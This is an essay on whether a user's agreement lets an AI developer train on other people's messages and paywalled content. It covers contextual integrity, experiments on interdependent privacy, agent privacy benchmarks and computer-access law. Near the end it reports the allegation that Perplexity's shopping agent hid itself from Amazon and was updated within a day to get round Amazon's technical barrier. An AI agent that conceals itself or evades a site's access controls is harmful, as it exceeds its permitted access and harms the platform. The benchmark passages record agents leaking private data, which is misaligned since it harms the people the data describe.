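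In *Clarification of the Status of Third Parties When Referenced by Human Subjects* (2002), the federal National Human Research Protections Advisory Committee preferred to weigh several factors when deciding whether someone a participant describes is also a research subject. These included how much information researchers collect about the person, how sensitive it is, whether they can record it without identifying anyone, and whether treating the person as a subject would harm the original participant. Someone who describes a violent father to a researcher, for instance, shouldn't have to get his permission first.

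These distinctions separate two things Ana might do. If she tells her agent in her own words that her brother is ill and she is worried, she is mostly describing her own life. If she lets the agent read his email to her, the developer gets his own account of his diagnosis, which is closer to the medical record, although he chose to send it to her.

When relatives did count as research subjects, the participant's consent didn't cover them. Researchers needed the relative's own consent or a waiver from the review board, which had no stake in the study's success. The board could grant a waiver only if the research carried no more than minimal risk and couldn't practicably go ahead without the waiver. The waiver also couldn't harm the relatives' rights and welfare, and researchers had to tell people more afterwards where appropriate.

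These federal rules don't normally bind a company that trains a commercial model, but the four conditions make a useful test. The risk from one email in a huge dataset may well be minimal, though that is harder to say of an email that mentions a rare diagnosis. The third condition is harder to meet. Contacting every correspondent would be impractical, but a developer can usually train without their emails. OpenAI, for example, says it mostly doesn't train on Gmail messages read through its connected app. Nobody tells the brother anything afterwards, either.

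Review boards' concern for outsiders has widened since then. *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* (2022), advice from a later federal committee, SACHRP, recommends that boards look for and reduce serious risks even to people who don't count as research subjects. One example is a study in which participants wear cameras or sensors that also record passers-by.

### When privacy depends on other people

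The father in Virginia could see the questionnaire, but people often don't know that someone else's choice has exposed them. Legal scholars have tried to describe how such exposure happens.

Barocas and Levy (2020), in *Privacy Dependencies*, identify three ways in which one person's privacy can depend on others. The first is through social ties, as when an observer learns about Ana's brother through his connection to her. In the simplest version, which a review in Jotwell describes as "passthrough", Alice passes on what Bob told her. The second is through similarity. If the brother's illness is hereditary, an observer who learns his diagnosis also learns something about his daughter and Ana. The third is through difference. The more a company knows about what is normal, the more someone who departs from it stands out.

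Joshua Fairfield and Christoph Engel's *Privacy as a Public Good* (2015) treats the problem as an economic one. Someone who is careless with data gets the benefit of a service but shares the harm with everyone else the data describe, much as a driver does with exhaust fumes. Even if everybody valued privacy equally, each person would have a reason to give away too much data, and the group would end up with less privacy than its members wanted. Giving each user better information wouldn't remove that incentive, so Fairfield and Engel look instead to experimental findings on how groups cooperate.

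Salomé Viljoen goes further in *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (2021). She distinguishes the "vertical" relation between a person and the company collecting data from the "horizontal" relations among people whom the data connect. Consent deals with the vertical relation, but much of the value of data comes from the horizontal ones, because a company can apply what it learns from one person to others like them. She therefore wants democratic institutions to decide which uses of data are legitimate. On her view, even the brother's consent wouldn't be enough, since his email could affect how a model treats other people with his illness.

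These theories show that Ana's choice affects other people, but that alone doesn't mean she needs their permission, because almost everything people do affects others. Munch and Mainz make this objection. They imagine Peter, who takes a genetic test and announces online that he is at risk of heart disease, which reveals the same risk for his identical twin, Carl. They would treat twins as a special case, since everyone knows that identical twins share their genes, but they argue against a general duty to keep quiet about oneself for other people's sake.

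Munch and Mainz's main argument is that a right is badly defined if the people who must respect it can't find out what it requires. For example, Miles tells a friend that his brother has been behaving oddly, carefully leaving out anything medical. The friend happens to have been reading medical journals and works out what is wrong. If Miles wronged his brother, he did so because of what his friend knew, which he had no way to check.

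One might object on her brother's behalf that Ana can't claim she didn't know what others could infer from the email, because it states his diagnosis outright. Munch and Mainz accept that sharing someone's private information is a familiar kind of privacy violation, and that people usually know when they are doing it. Their argument is a stronger defense of Ana when she describes her own life than when she shares her brother's words.

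An agent complicates this because it may open hundreds of messages Ana has forgotten about, while a setting she never looked at permits training. She may then have as good an excuse as Miles. The developer doesn't, since it designed the setting and knows that inboxes are full of other people's messages. Munch and Mainz similarly argue that companies releasing supposedly anonymous databases still have duties, because the risks are well known in their profession. So the less Ana can be expected to know, the more responsibility falls on the developer. Her ignorance also makes her consent less informed, which gives the developer weaker grounds for relying on it.

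### What a recipient is free to do

People often share messages they receive. Ana can read her brother's email aloud to her husband, ask a friend who is a nurse what the diagnosis means, or put the text through a translation program. Nobody thinks she needs his written permission, unless he asked her to keep it secret. His illness is also part of her life, because she may have to look after him, and if it is hereditary she may get it too.

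Giving a veto to everyone mentioned would be intolerable. It would let a violent father stop his daughter from talking about him to a therapist, and it would end most memoirs and a good deal of journalism. Ana often couldn't ask for permission without doing harm. To get the doctor's consent, she would have to reveal that her brother had written about him, and asking her niece might reveal a test result the girl hasn't heard about. The worry is realistic, since some researchers in the Virginia case gave up useful work when they were unsure whose consent they needed.

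Defenders of training can add that people learn from what they hear. If the nurse understands the illness better after reading the email, and so treats her next patient better, she hasn't wronged the brother. Defenders can argue that the same is true when a model improves by training on the email.

The usual reply is that telling a person differs from supplying a training set in scale, permanence and purpose. Scale is the weakest of these on its own, because a model may serve hundreds of millions of people but won't normally repeat the email to any of them. A talkative cousin could do the brother more damage. Scale matters more when he tries to protect himself. He can choose not to confide in the cousin, but if most people he writes to use agents with training switched on, he can keep his emails out of training sets only by not writing to those people.

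Permanence is a somewhat better argument, because deleting the email later wouldn't undo the training. Nobody can wipe a nurse's memory either, but the brother can find out whom Ana told, ask the nurse to keep it to herself, and complain if she doesn't. If a model is trained on the email, he probably won't know there is anything to complain about. How much this matters depends on how much the model retained about him, which may be very little.

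The most important difference is purpose. The nurse read the email to help Ana and learned from it in the process, while training serves the developer's own products. That alone doesn't make training wrong, since novelists use their friends' troubles for profit and many people put up with it. But purpose matters here because Ana could still use her agent, show the email to anyone and write a book about her family if the developer never trained on it. She would lose at most the chance to donate the email and a small share of the benefit from a better model. The argument against a general veto therefore supports her use of the agent much more strongly than it supports the training.

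Even where Ana is free to share, that doesn't let her waive her brother's claims against the person she shares with. She can tell a friend where he hides his spare key without giving the friend permission to go in. It is harder to say whether he has a comparable claim over information. Munch and Mainz leave open the possibility that there are few or no limits on reasoning from what one has already learned. If her brother has no claim against training, the developer doesn't need Ana's consent on his account. If he has one, only he, or someone with authority to act for him, can waive it.

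## Do users protect other people's information when they decide for them?

Someone could defend Ana's choice by its results, even if she has no authority to agree for her brother. The argument is that she loves him and would refuse if training on his email might hurt him, so he ends up about as safe as if the developer had asked him. Proxy consent in medicine rests on a similar assumption. The defence works only if people look after others when handling their information, which researchers have tested.

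### Pizza for friends' addresses

The best-known test took place at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, during the rollout of a digital wallet to thousands of students. Students could get pizza in return for their friends' email addresses, and this small incentive sharply reduced the share who protected their friends' privacy (Athey, Catalini and colleagues, *The Digital Privacy Paradox and Choice Architecture*, 2026; first version 2017).

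This was a field experiment, so it is better evidence of what people do than a survey would be. It is weaker evidence about sensitive information, because an email address is fairly minor and a student may reasonably have thought that no friend would mind. Some students did protect their friends when there was no pizza, so they weren't all indifferent, but fewer did when pizza was offered, which suggests that a small incentive was enough to change some students' minds.

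The students also gave up their own data for convenience, or after seeing reassuring but irrelevant information, regardless of what they had said about valuing privacy. *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (2026), which reports a separate field experiment, attributes such behaviour to uncertainty about risk. If so, a student who hands over a friend's address may care about the friend but have no idea what could happen to the address. Ana is at least as uncertain about what would happen to her brother's email in training.

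### What is a friend's profile worth?

In *Using Conjoint Analysis to Investigate the Value of Interdependent Privacy*, Pu and Grossklags (2015) tried to put a dollar value on friends' data. They asked 400 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, to rank nine versions of an imaginary social app. The versions differed in price (free or $1.99), in how many of the user's friends had the app, and in what data it collected about the user and their friends. A "full profile" included email address, birthday, photos and location. Pu and Grossklags converted participants' dislike of the data collection into dollars by comparing it with their dislike of paying $1.99. They told about half the participants that friends' data made the app work better, and the rest that it didn't.

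| What people would pay to keep private | Friends' data doesn't help the app | Friends' data helps the app |
|---|---|---|
| Their own basic profile | $0.55 | $0.48 |
| Their own full profile | $2.31 | $2.04 |
| All their friends' basic profiles | $0.23 | $0.07 |
| All their friends' full profiles | $1.56 | $0.98 |

The last two rows cover all of a participant's friends together. A full profile came to less than three cents per friend when divided by the number of friends each participant reported. Pu and Grossklags concluded that users behave like "privacy egoists".

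The dollar figures are less reliable than they look. Pu and Grossklags report $1.56 and $0.98 for friends' full profiles, but combining their conversion rate with their average ratings gives about $0.98 and $0.72. They probably converted each person's answers before averaging, which can produce a different result. People value their own data more than their friends' under either calculation, so the main finding holds. They also excluded 199 of the 400 responses because the rankings made no sense, such as those that put a costly, intrusive app above a free one that collected nothing about the user. They suspect the survey made privacy more prominent than it is in life, which would mean that real users care even less.

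The three-cent figure is an average over everyone on a friends list, most of whom are probably acquaintances. It is weak evidence of how much Ana values her brother's information, and somewhat better evidence of how much she values that of the plumber and the former colleague, whose messages are in the same inbox. An agent that searches the inbox may read messages from all three.

Two other results are more favorable to users. In interviews before the experiment, 13 of 18 people said they cared what an app collected about their friends, but only 2 raised it unprompted. For their own data, the figures were 13 and 4. Pu and Grossklags also cite a survey of 199 Facebook users by Krasnova and colleagues, in which people often seemed more worried about the release of their friends' data than of their own. Many people evidently have this concern but don't think of it when they install an app.

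People also put a higher value on friends' full profiles when the app had no use for them. A follow-up, *Valuating Friends' Privacy* (Pu and Grossklags, 2017), confirmed that it matters whether friends' data is relevant to the app and whether it is anonymous. Training on the email resembles the case where the app has no use for the data, because Ana's agent can explain the email without that training. If the result carries over, people who are willing to let an agent read a friend's message would be less willing to let a developer train on it, provided they noticed the difference.

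### One quiz, 87 million people

Facebook used to let an app ask the person installing it for access to information about that person's friends. In a count that Pu and Grossklags reproduce, only 206 of the 9,411 most popular apps asked for friends' birthdays, but people installed those apps so often that the requests added up to more than 19 million.

One app that used this access was a personality quiz that supplied data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that worked on the 2016 American election. According to *Exploring interdependent privacy* (Franz and Benlian, 2022), 270,000 people installed the quiz and the company obtained personal data on an estimated 87 million, so more than 99% of the people affected had not installed it. That is about 322 people for each installation, which is consistent with a Pew survey from the period that found users had over 300 friends on average.

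The UK's Information Commissioner's Office fined Facebook £500,000 in 2018, the most the law then allowed. It found that Facebook had let app developers access people's information without clear enough consent, even when those people had never used the app and were only friends with someone who had. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle a broader US Federal Trade Commission case. The commission alleged, among other things, that apps could read what people had shared only with friends if one of those friends used the app, and that many people didn't know they had to opt out of this separately.

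Facebook had already changed the rule by then. In 2014 it announced that an app could no longer collect friends' information through a user unless those friends also used the app, and it gave existing apps about a year to comply. The change took the decision away from people installing apps, rather than trying to make them more considerate with, for example, a clearer warning. Under a similar rule, Ana's agreement to training would cover her brother's email only if he had agreed too.

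Many of the 270,000 people who accepted the quiz's permission screen may not have realised that it covered anyone else, and nobody knows how many people saw it and declined. The case therefore can't show that those who accepted knowingly betrayed their friends, but it does show that a huge disclosure doesn't require much callousness or many people. Franz and Benlian cite a calculation by Symeonidis and colleagues that a Facebook user had a better than 80% chance of some friend passing their data to an app.

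The phone app Neon, briefly popular in the United States in September 2025, paid users up to $30 a day to let it record their phone calls, and it sold the data to AI companies. Neon said that it recorded only its own user's side of a call unless the other person was also using Neon. Under that policy, the other speaker was better protected than Ana's brother, whose words can enter training even though he never signed up for anything. But one side of a call can reveal a lot about the other person. If Ana said, "So the scan shows it has spread?", the recording would include her brother's medical news even without his voice.

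Neon went offline within days, after TechCrunch found that logged-in users could access other users' phone numbers, recordings and transcripts. Its brief success shows that some people will sell conversations in which others have a stake, but not whether they would have sold the other person's half, which Neon said it wasn't buying.

### What happens when people are reminded

A reminder should help a lot if people neglect others' privacy because they don't think of it, but should make little difference if they don't care.

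Franz and Benlian tested this on 330 Instagram users, with a scenario based on a real Instagram prompt that encourages people to share information about others. When they made the other people more noticeable in the design, participants became 62% less likely to disclose those people's information. They explain the result with a framework by Kamleitner and Mitchell, in which a person who is to protect someone else must first realise that she is transferring data, then recognise that the data also belongs to others, and then respect their rights. Franz and Benlian's measurements fitted this sequence.

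When a training switch is on, Ana can miss the first step, which is noticing that data is being transferred. She thinks she is getting help with an email, and her screen shows no transfer to a training set. OpenAI's phrase "your content" then makes the second step harder, because it suggests that the information is all hers. She may never reach the third step, where her love for her brother would affect her decision.

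This is the best evidence against the pessimistic view, but participants were responding to a scenario and had nothing to lose by being considerate. In the MIT experiment, where students made real choices about a wallet, more information about privacy trade-offs didn't stop them from acting against their stated preferences. A reminder about a friend may work better than a notice about one's own data, but I expect the effect outside a survey to be well below 62%.

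*Keep them out of It!* (2025), an experiment by Gerhards, Friehe and Weber, found a more modest concern for others. Participants named the price they would accept for personal data when selling it could also expose someone else. According to King's Business School's *People less willing to share personal data when it risks others' privacy* (2025), participants wanted about €0.60 more when the sale could cost the other person an expected €2, or about 30% of that person's expected loss. Prompts to think about social norms cut their willingness to sell by 10 to 12.5%.

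The participants asked for about the same extra amount whether the harm was certain or had only a 50% chance. The researchers suggest that people were following a moral rule rather than weighing costs and benefits. If so, the three-cent figure is misleading, because someone whose rule is "don't hand over friends' data" won't pay 300 times as much to protect 300 friends. *Measuring Lay Reactions to Personal Data Markets* offers some support for this. More than 40% of people asked to price the data of a website's users refused to name any price, and offering those users a share of the proceeds didn't make people more willing.

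Reminders would still leave the brother's information at risk. Even if they made each of his 50 correspondents 62% less likely to opt in, the chance that at least one does would fall only from the earlier 92% to a little over 60%.

### Do they know what the other person wants?

A considerate person can still misjudge what others want kept private. In *It's My Agent, Not Me*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025) asked 169 Americans to judge messages that revealed private information, such as a friend's recent trauma. Each participant took the part of the sender, the recipient or the person described, and rated nine versions of each message, from vague and anonymous to detailed with the person named. For some participants, the sender's AI agent sent the message automatically.

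When a message was about someone else, senders were on average no more permissive than the people it described, although the study was too small to rule out a gap of about ten percentage points. Both groups objected more when a message was easier to trace to a person, and participants were stricter about identifying details when an AI agent sent the message.

The averages obscure a lot of disagreement. Two people who played the same part in the same scenario agreed on only 59% of the versions, compared with about 50% expected by chance. Ana could therefore be as careful with her brother's email as she would want him to be with hers, and still allow something he would refuse. Unlike the participants, who were imagining their friends, she can draw on knowing him, but that helps much less in judging what his doctor would refuse. The participants were also judging messages to other people, so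 their answers aren't evidence of what they would think of AI training.

An agent might notice other people's interests when its user doesn't. *IDP-Bench* (Hussain, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models on 97 everyday scenarios involving things like group chats and shared photos. Six of the models recognised more than 90% of the time that the information belonged to several people. But five of the eight scored below 77% on whether sharing it was appropriate, even though the right answer was always no. These were older models, from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, so today's agents may do much better. Even an agent with good judgement about sharing couldn't keep an email from the developer, which normally receives it as soon as the agent reads it. The developer would have to act on the agent's judgement by leaving the email out of training.

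Researchers could test this more directly by showing some users of an agent the ordinary training switch, and others the same switch with a line explaining that it covers messages other people sent them. They could record what both groups chose and then ask the correspondents what they would have wanted. If far fewer users agreed to training when shown the extra line, that would suggest that users do care about other people's information but that current settings don't prompt them to consider it. The correspondents' answers would show how often even the users who read the extra line made a choice their correspondents didn't want.

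## Does training on what a user sees respect the terms on which it was shared?

Ana's brother would be glad for her to read the email about his diagnosis but upset if his employer read it, although the diagnosis is equally private in both cases. Contextual integrity, a theory of privacy by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, explains the difference by where the information goes and on what terms. It offers a way to judge training on the email even if people disagree about who owns it.

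### Five parameters and two stages

Nissenbaum (2004), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, built on the political philosopher Michael Walzer's idea that different spheres of social life have their own standards of justice. Health care, education and family life also have their own norms about information. A patient describes symptoms to a doctor, who may tell a specialist but not the patient's employer.

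Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, says that stating such a norm fully requires specifying five parameters: the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information, and the transmission principle (the condition on which the information passes). "In confidence", "for sale", "required by law" and "with consent" are all transmission principles. Privacy in this sense isn't secrecy, so a patient loses no privacy when a specialist receives a scan she needs.

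The theory has two stages for judging a new flow of information. The first is to compare the flow with the existing norms of its setting. If it breaks one, there is a presumption against it. The second is to assess whether the new flow might be better than the old norm, by considering who gains and loses, then wider values such as fairness and autonomy, and then the purposes of the setting itself.

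That last step is the most distinctive. Doctors keep secrets partly because patients who fear exposure may lie to them or stay away, which endangers other people's health as well as their own. Protecting health can also be a reason to share a patient's information, and can support a rule that doctors report contagious diseases to health officials whether or not the patient agrees.

### The brother's email, three times

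| Parameter | Ana reads the email | Her agent summarises it | The developer trains on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Her brother | Her brother | Her brother |
| Type of information | His diagnosis | His diagnosis | His diagnosis |
| Sender | Her brother | Ana, through her agent | Ana, through her agent |
| Recipient | Ana, as his sister | The developer, as Ana's service provider | The developer, as a maker of models |
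| Transmission principle | In confidence, within the family | Only to answer Ana's request | To keep and reuse, because Ana agreed |

Ana breaks no norm by reading the email. When her agent summarises it, a company receives her brother's diagnosis, so the sender, the recipient and the transmission principle all change. Some people would already call this a breach of confidence. But the flow does well at the second stage, because her brother wrote to help her understand his illness, and the summary serves that purpose.

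Training changes the transmission principle again, along with the role in which the developer holds the email. Ana's consent changes only the transmission principle, from "only to answer Ana's request" to "because Ana agreed". The developer is still a software company rather than a relative, and the diagnosis is still someone else's. Nissenbaum treats consent as one transmission principle among many, and notes that it need not come from the subject, since a norm may call for a parent's or guardian's consent instead. But some norm has to give that person the authority to consent, and, as discussed under proxies, no ordinary norm gives it to the sister of a competent adult.

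She makes a similar point about Cambridge Analytica. People were angry that the company had bypassed the subjects' consent, but they also objected to a political consultancy having the data at all. A better consent screen would have dealt with only the first complaint.

The developer could reply that contextual integrity is about information passing from one party to another, and that it already received the email when the agent read it. Training later on its own stored copy would therefore involve no new transfer of information.

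One answer is that the theory describes recipients by their roles, and providing a service is a different role from making models. Another is that reuse breaks the condition on which the developer received the text. A third is to add a sixth parameter for use. Nissenbaum reports that the computer scientist Anupam Datta urged her to do this, and that she is "increasingly persuaded" it may be necessary. She worried that a company can buy another company to get data that the two could not lawfully have exchanged. Training on stored messages raises the same difficulty without a takeover, so the case for a sixth parameter looks even stronger here.

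At the second stage, the developer and its future customers benefit from training, though very little from any one email. Thousands of patients' own accounts might together help a model explain illnesses much better. This resembles the public health argument, but doctors report a disease to particular officials for a particular purpose, whereas a general training set has no such limits. The brother runs a small risk of exposure and has no say. And if people came to expect that their emails to relatives would be used to train a model, some would confide less, which would defeat the purpose of writing to family. Nobody knows how many would. On balance, training on this email seems to fail the test, though training on one that contained only "lunch at one?" might well pass.

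Removing the name of the illness may not be enough, because a reader can often infer it. Nissenbaum discusses the American retailer Target, which worked out from customers' shopping which of them were pregnant. She suggests that in such cases the stricter norms for information about pregnancy should also cover the purchases that reveal it. Similarly, if the brother mentions only a drug that doctors prescribe for a single disease, the norms for the diagnosis should cover the name of the drug.

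### A post that anyone can read

Suppose a friend of the brother starts an online fundraiser that names him and describes his illness, and Ana's agent reads the page. The subject and the type of information are the same as in the email, but the sender is now the friend, the recipients are possible donors, and the condition is that anyone may look while the appeal runs. Training again changes the recipient, which becomes the developer, and the transmission principle, since the developer can keep using the text after the appeal ends.

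Nissenbaum rejects the argument, which developers may make, that public information is public. She says that ten shoppers who each glance into your trolley are different from one company that records its contents ten times. Still, the friend wanted strangers to read the fundraiser, so its norms are looser than the email's, and it is less clear that training would break them. Training on a post about how a politician voted would not break any norms, because constituents expect to know.

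Ana's consent matters even less here than it did for the email. She is neither the subject nor the original sender, and the developer could fetch the page without her unless the site blocks its crawler.

### Alice's divorce

*What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (Brown, Lee and colleagues, 2022) applied these ideas to training before ChatGPT existed. In its main example, Alice texts Bob that she is getting divorced. Bob asks about custody of the children, then messages Charlie about the divorce. If a developer deletes everything Alice wrote, Bob's question still reveals the divorce, and even if the developer deletes their whole conversation, Bob's message to Charlie remains.

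They also found a real case in the emails of the energy company Enron, which researchers have used for years. An employee had sent his or her wife's social security number to a colleague to arrange insurance. The wife didn't work at Enron, so protecting her own email account would not have kept her number out of the collection.

Information can still be private when many people know it. More than 300 journalists discussed the Panama Papers, a leak about offshore companies, for a year before publishing. A developer that trained a model on their emails during that year could have exposed the investigation.

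This causes trouble for differential privacy, a mathematical method that limits how much any one record can affect a trained model. Suppose D and D′ are two datasets that differ in one record, A is the training procedure, and S is any set of models it might produce. The method guarantees that

Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ S].

A small ε means that a single record makes little difference to the result. If a record is everything one user wrote, and ε is 1, then adding or removing Ana's data can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, or about 2.7. But if five people have written about her brother's diagnosis, the limit for all five together is e^(5ε), or about 148, which guarantees very little. Brown and colleagues point out that actual leakage is usually well below these limits, but they object that the method protects a unit of data, such as one user's messages, while a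 secret may be spread over several people's messages.

They asked whether users can give informed consent to training, and answered "Mostly not" for two reasons. Even experts only partly understood the risks, and everyone who holds a piece of information would have to agree to release it. The second reason seems too broad. Ana's brother could publish his own diagnosis without asking the friends he has told. Contextual integrity avoids this problem because it distinguishes the person the information is about from the people who know it.

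They recommended training shared models only on text that its authors meant for the public, and using private text only to personalise a model that runs locally for one user. Technical progress has partly addressed their concerns. They thought the methods of the time could not recognise context, but most of the models that Hussain and colleagues tested could tell that information belonged to several people. A developer could now use a model to find and exclude messages like Bob's, although it would miss some. Personalisation has also become easier, because an agent can load old messages into its context window instead of being trained on them.

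The consent problem remains, and developers have not followed the recommendation. King and colleagues found that Microsoft and Meta may train on people's chats and on what they do in the companies' other products. Brown and colleagues report that Crisis Text Line, a crisis helpline, admitted sharing data from private messages to help a for-profit company train language models for customer service. People had written those messages when they were desperate, in a setting far removed from customer service.

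### What the tests of agents measure

Researchers now use contextual integrity mostly to test how models behave in use. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) calls it the de facto standard framework and contrasts the risks of a running agent with the older worry that models memorise their training data.

Early privacy tests gave models short stories. In one of these tests, ConfAIde, GPT-4 revealed private information in unsuitable contexts 39% of the time, according to *Loyal Agents* (2026). *MPCI-Bench* (2026) reports that researchers then tested agents that carry out tasks, and that some compared what a model judges to be right with what it does.

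*AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent test of this kind. It has 936 tasks set in simulated versions of services such as Gmail, Slack and WhatsApp, where the files the agent needs to read contain information it should not pass on. In one task, a recruiter asks for an update on a job candidate. The agent finds a sensitive background check and includes it in a message to the hiring manager, who didn't need it.

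The team tested 12 combinations of a model and the software that operates it. Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code did best, disclosing something it shouldn't have in 32.5% of tasks, and Gemini 3.8 Flash in Google's agent kit did worst, at 94.4%. All 12 completed more than 93% of the tasks, so poor task performance doesn't explain the high disclosure rates. The software also mattered, since Opus 5's rate was 43.6% in OpenClaw, another agent program.

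These rates don't show how often agents disclose information in ordinary use. The team kept only tasks in which another agent, running GPT-5.6 Sol, had already made a disclosure, and worded the instructions to make disclosure more likely.

When Opus 5 in Claude Code attempted each task five times, it disclosed something at least once in 46% of tasks. If each attempt had carried an independent 32.5% risk, the figure would have been 1 − 0.675^5, or about 86%. The agent therefore tended to fail repeatedly on the same tasks, which suggests that it misjudges certain situations rather than failing at random.

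Agents were also much better at protecting information that looks sensitive. On average they disclosed 17.1% of the credit card details but 84.7% of the personal preferences. This would help Ana's brother somewhat, because the agents disclosed health information less often than most other kinds, but his remarks about his marriage or his boss might be less safe.

*A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity* (Ebead, Formanek and Leibo, 2026) found a similar weakness in simulated conversations, where one model held private information and another tried to get it. The models holding the information shared it with people who were entitled to it and needed it, but also with people who weren't entitled to it.

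Training can reduce such mistakes. *Loyal Agents* describes how Lan and colleagues taught a model these norms through reinforcement learning, rewarding it for good behaviour on a small set of invented examples. The model then made far fewer improper disclosures and did its tasks just as well as before. AirGapAgent instead lets the agent see only the data relevant to its task. This might help the brother more, because it could also keep his email from the developer when the task doesn't need it.

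Almost all of this work concerns what an agent tells other people. For each piece of protected information, AgentCIScope lists the participants who must not receive it, such as the hiring manager, but the developer isn't a participant. An agent could get a perfect score while its developer keeps every background check for training. If researchers added the developer to the list, every agent that runs on its developer's servers would fail as soon as it opened the file. A useful test would have to check what the developer keeps and reuses, which nobody can learn by watching the agent.

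Researchers also dispute whether such tests measure contextual integrity at all. In *Position*, Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025) checked nine earlier works on language models against the theory's main claims. Seven described information flows properly, with all five parameters. But all nine replaced norms with something easier to obtain, such as laws or survey answers, and none carried out the second stage.

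Shvartzshnaider and Duddu argue that neither substitute is good enough. Photographing a stranger on a train may be legal and still violate their privacy. Doctors may be right to report infections even if their patients dislike it. They also found that none of the nine had checked whether a model changes its answer when someone rewords the question or reorders the options.

AgentCIScope, a later benchmark, is open to the same criticism. It used seven laws, including the EU's data protection regulation, and had a language model play three people with strict, moderate and relaxed views on privacy. It treated a piece of information as protected only if all three objected to its disclosure. Human reviewers largely agreed with the results, so the benchmark probably catches disclosures that most people would call wrong. It is less reliable for disputed cases, such as training on a relative's email.

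### Objections to the theory

Developers can argue that agents are new and norms for them are still forming. Companies made a similar argument in 2011, when the US government was preparing a principle that companies should use data in ways consistent with the context in which people provided it. Google said that new services quickly change what consumers expect. AT&T said that the power of new media lay in unexpected uses of content.

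Nissenbaum (2015), in *Respecting Context to Protect Privacy*, argues that the context that matters is the social domain, not the technology or business model. If either of those set the context, a company's own plans would determine what people could expect from it. On this view, an email to a sister about an illness belongs to family life whether she opens it herself or has an agent read it. Mussgnug (2024), in *Technology as uncharted territory*, similarly argues that treating AI as new ethical ground leads people to disregard norms that already apply.

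This reply works better for the summary than for the training. Families developed their habits of keeping confidences when nobody could train a model on a letter, so those habits include no rule about it. Nissenbaum accepts that many new practices have no good precedent, and says an evaluator can then assess interests, values and purposes directly. But she doesn't rank these, and a developer that cares most about medical progress could weigh them differently from the brother and reach the opposite answer.

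Another complaint is that the theory favours custom. Nissenbaum admits that it does at first, because she presumes an established norm reflects "a settled accommodation" between different interests. She knows critics think norms survive because they suit powerful people, and she hopes the second stage will expose the bad norms.

This bias now protects Ana's brother, but it could later work against him. If people get used to training by default over ten years, a relative's email in a training set may come to seem normal, and the presumption would then favour the developer. Only the second stage could still count against the training, and people have little reason to ask for it when change is gradual.

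People also disagree about the norms. Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, asked 300 American ChatGPT users to rate the appropriateness of 30 short scenarios each, in which someone shared their chats. The average rating was 37.6 out of 100. Contextual integrity predicts that the recipient matters, but participants rated sharing with a hospital about the same as sharing with a big technology company. The purpose made no detectable difference either, whether it was training future models, advertising or fighting terrorism.

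How the sharing happened did matter. Ratings were about four points lower when the company collected the chats without telling users than when it asked for consent beforehand. Telling users without asking them was about as acceptable as asking. Removing personal details raised ratings by about two points. These effects are small beside the general disapproval, and Tran and colleagues suggest that people may object to sharing chats whatever the reason. Two larger studies that Nissenbaum cites, including one on public records that she ran with Kirsten Martin, found that people do respond to all five parameters.

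The survey asked about users' own chats, so it can't show what people think about training on messages they received. It did find that participants were, on average, unwilling to give a chatbot access to their email in return for more personalized answers, scoring 16.6 on a scale where 50 was neutral.

Nissenbaum would say that a survey of preferences doesn't settle what a norm is or whether it is a good one. That is reasonable, but someone still has to decide those questions. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu propose discussions among groups such as researchers, officials and industry. Their examples don't include people like Ana's brother, who would need to take part if the aim is to find out the terms on which people write to each other.

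In *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online*, Nissenbaum (2011) also doubted that private agreements are enough. She criticised the idea that people can understand every relevant fact when they make an individual deal with a company that collects data. She wanted shared rules for each setting that limit what companies may collect and pass on. Such rules could also protect the brother, who is not a party to Ana's agreement.

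Contextual integrity is much less useful to the newspaper whose article Ana's agent read. The theory concerns personal information, and an article about interest rates may contain none. If the article describes a patient, the theory can help protect the patient, but not the publisher, whose complaint is about copying. "For sale" is one of Nissenbaum's transmission principles, and the newspaper did sell Ana access on certain terms. But a theory of privacy can't determine how much copying those terms allow, or whether a developer needs permission for the rest.

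## Does a user's login entitle the developer to what lies behind it?

The newspaper sold Ana a login so that she could read its articles. When her agent used the login to open one, the newspaper's server sent the article to a browser running on the developer's computer. Computer-access law determines whether the developer had any right to get past the paywall. In the United States, that law is mostly the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

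The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a 1986 anti-hacking law, makes it a crime to obtain information from a computer by intentionally accessing it without authorisation or by exceeding one's authorisation. Victims can also sue if their losses reach $5,000 within a year.

### From Power Ventures to Perplexity

Power Ventures ran a social network that competed with Facebook. It accessed Facebook users' accounts with their permission, and continued after Facebook sent a letter telling it to stop. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that continuing after the letter violated the CFAA. Power needed permission from both the users, who controlled their own pages, and Facebook, which stored them. The law firm Jones Day, in *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform*, describes the result as allowing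 a platform to shut out a third party even when users have willingly shared their passwords. If the same rule covered Ana's agent, the newspaper could end the developer's access with a letter, even if Ana wanted it to continue.

Amazon relied on this rule against Perplexity, whose Comet browser includes an AI agent that can find and buy things on Amazon through a customer's account when she asks it to. In a cease-and-desist letter of 31 October 2025, Amazon (2025) accused Perplexity of hiding the agent from Amazon's systems and objected that Perplexity's terms gave it broad rights to collect customers' passwords, payment methods and shopping histories. Amazon sued in November. Its complaint, as described in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, alleges that Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August and that Perplexity released an update within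 24 hours to get round it.

On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney followed *Power Ventures* and barred Perplexity from using AI agents to access Amazon's systems. She also ordered Perplexity to destroy all the Amazon data its agents had obtained. The Ninth Circuit suspended the order during Perplexity's appeal and threw it out on 4 August.

### Who enters the site?

The decision depended on how Comet works, which the law firm WSGR describes based on the opinion. The user's browser requests a page from Amazon's server, which sends it to her computer. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it from her computer to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site. The Assistant then acts on the page in her browser, and Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's.

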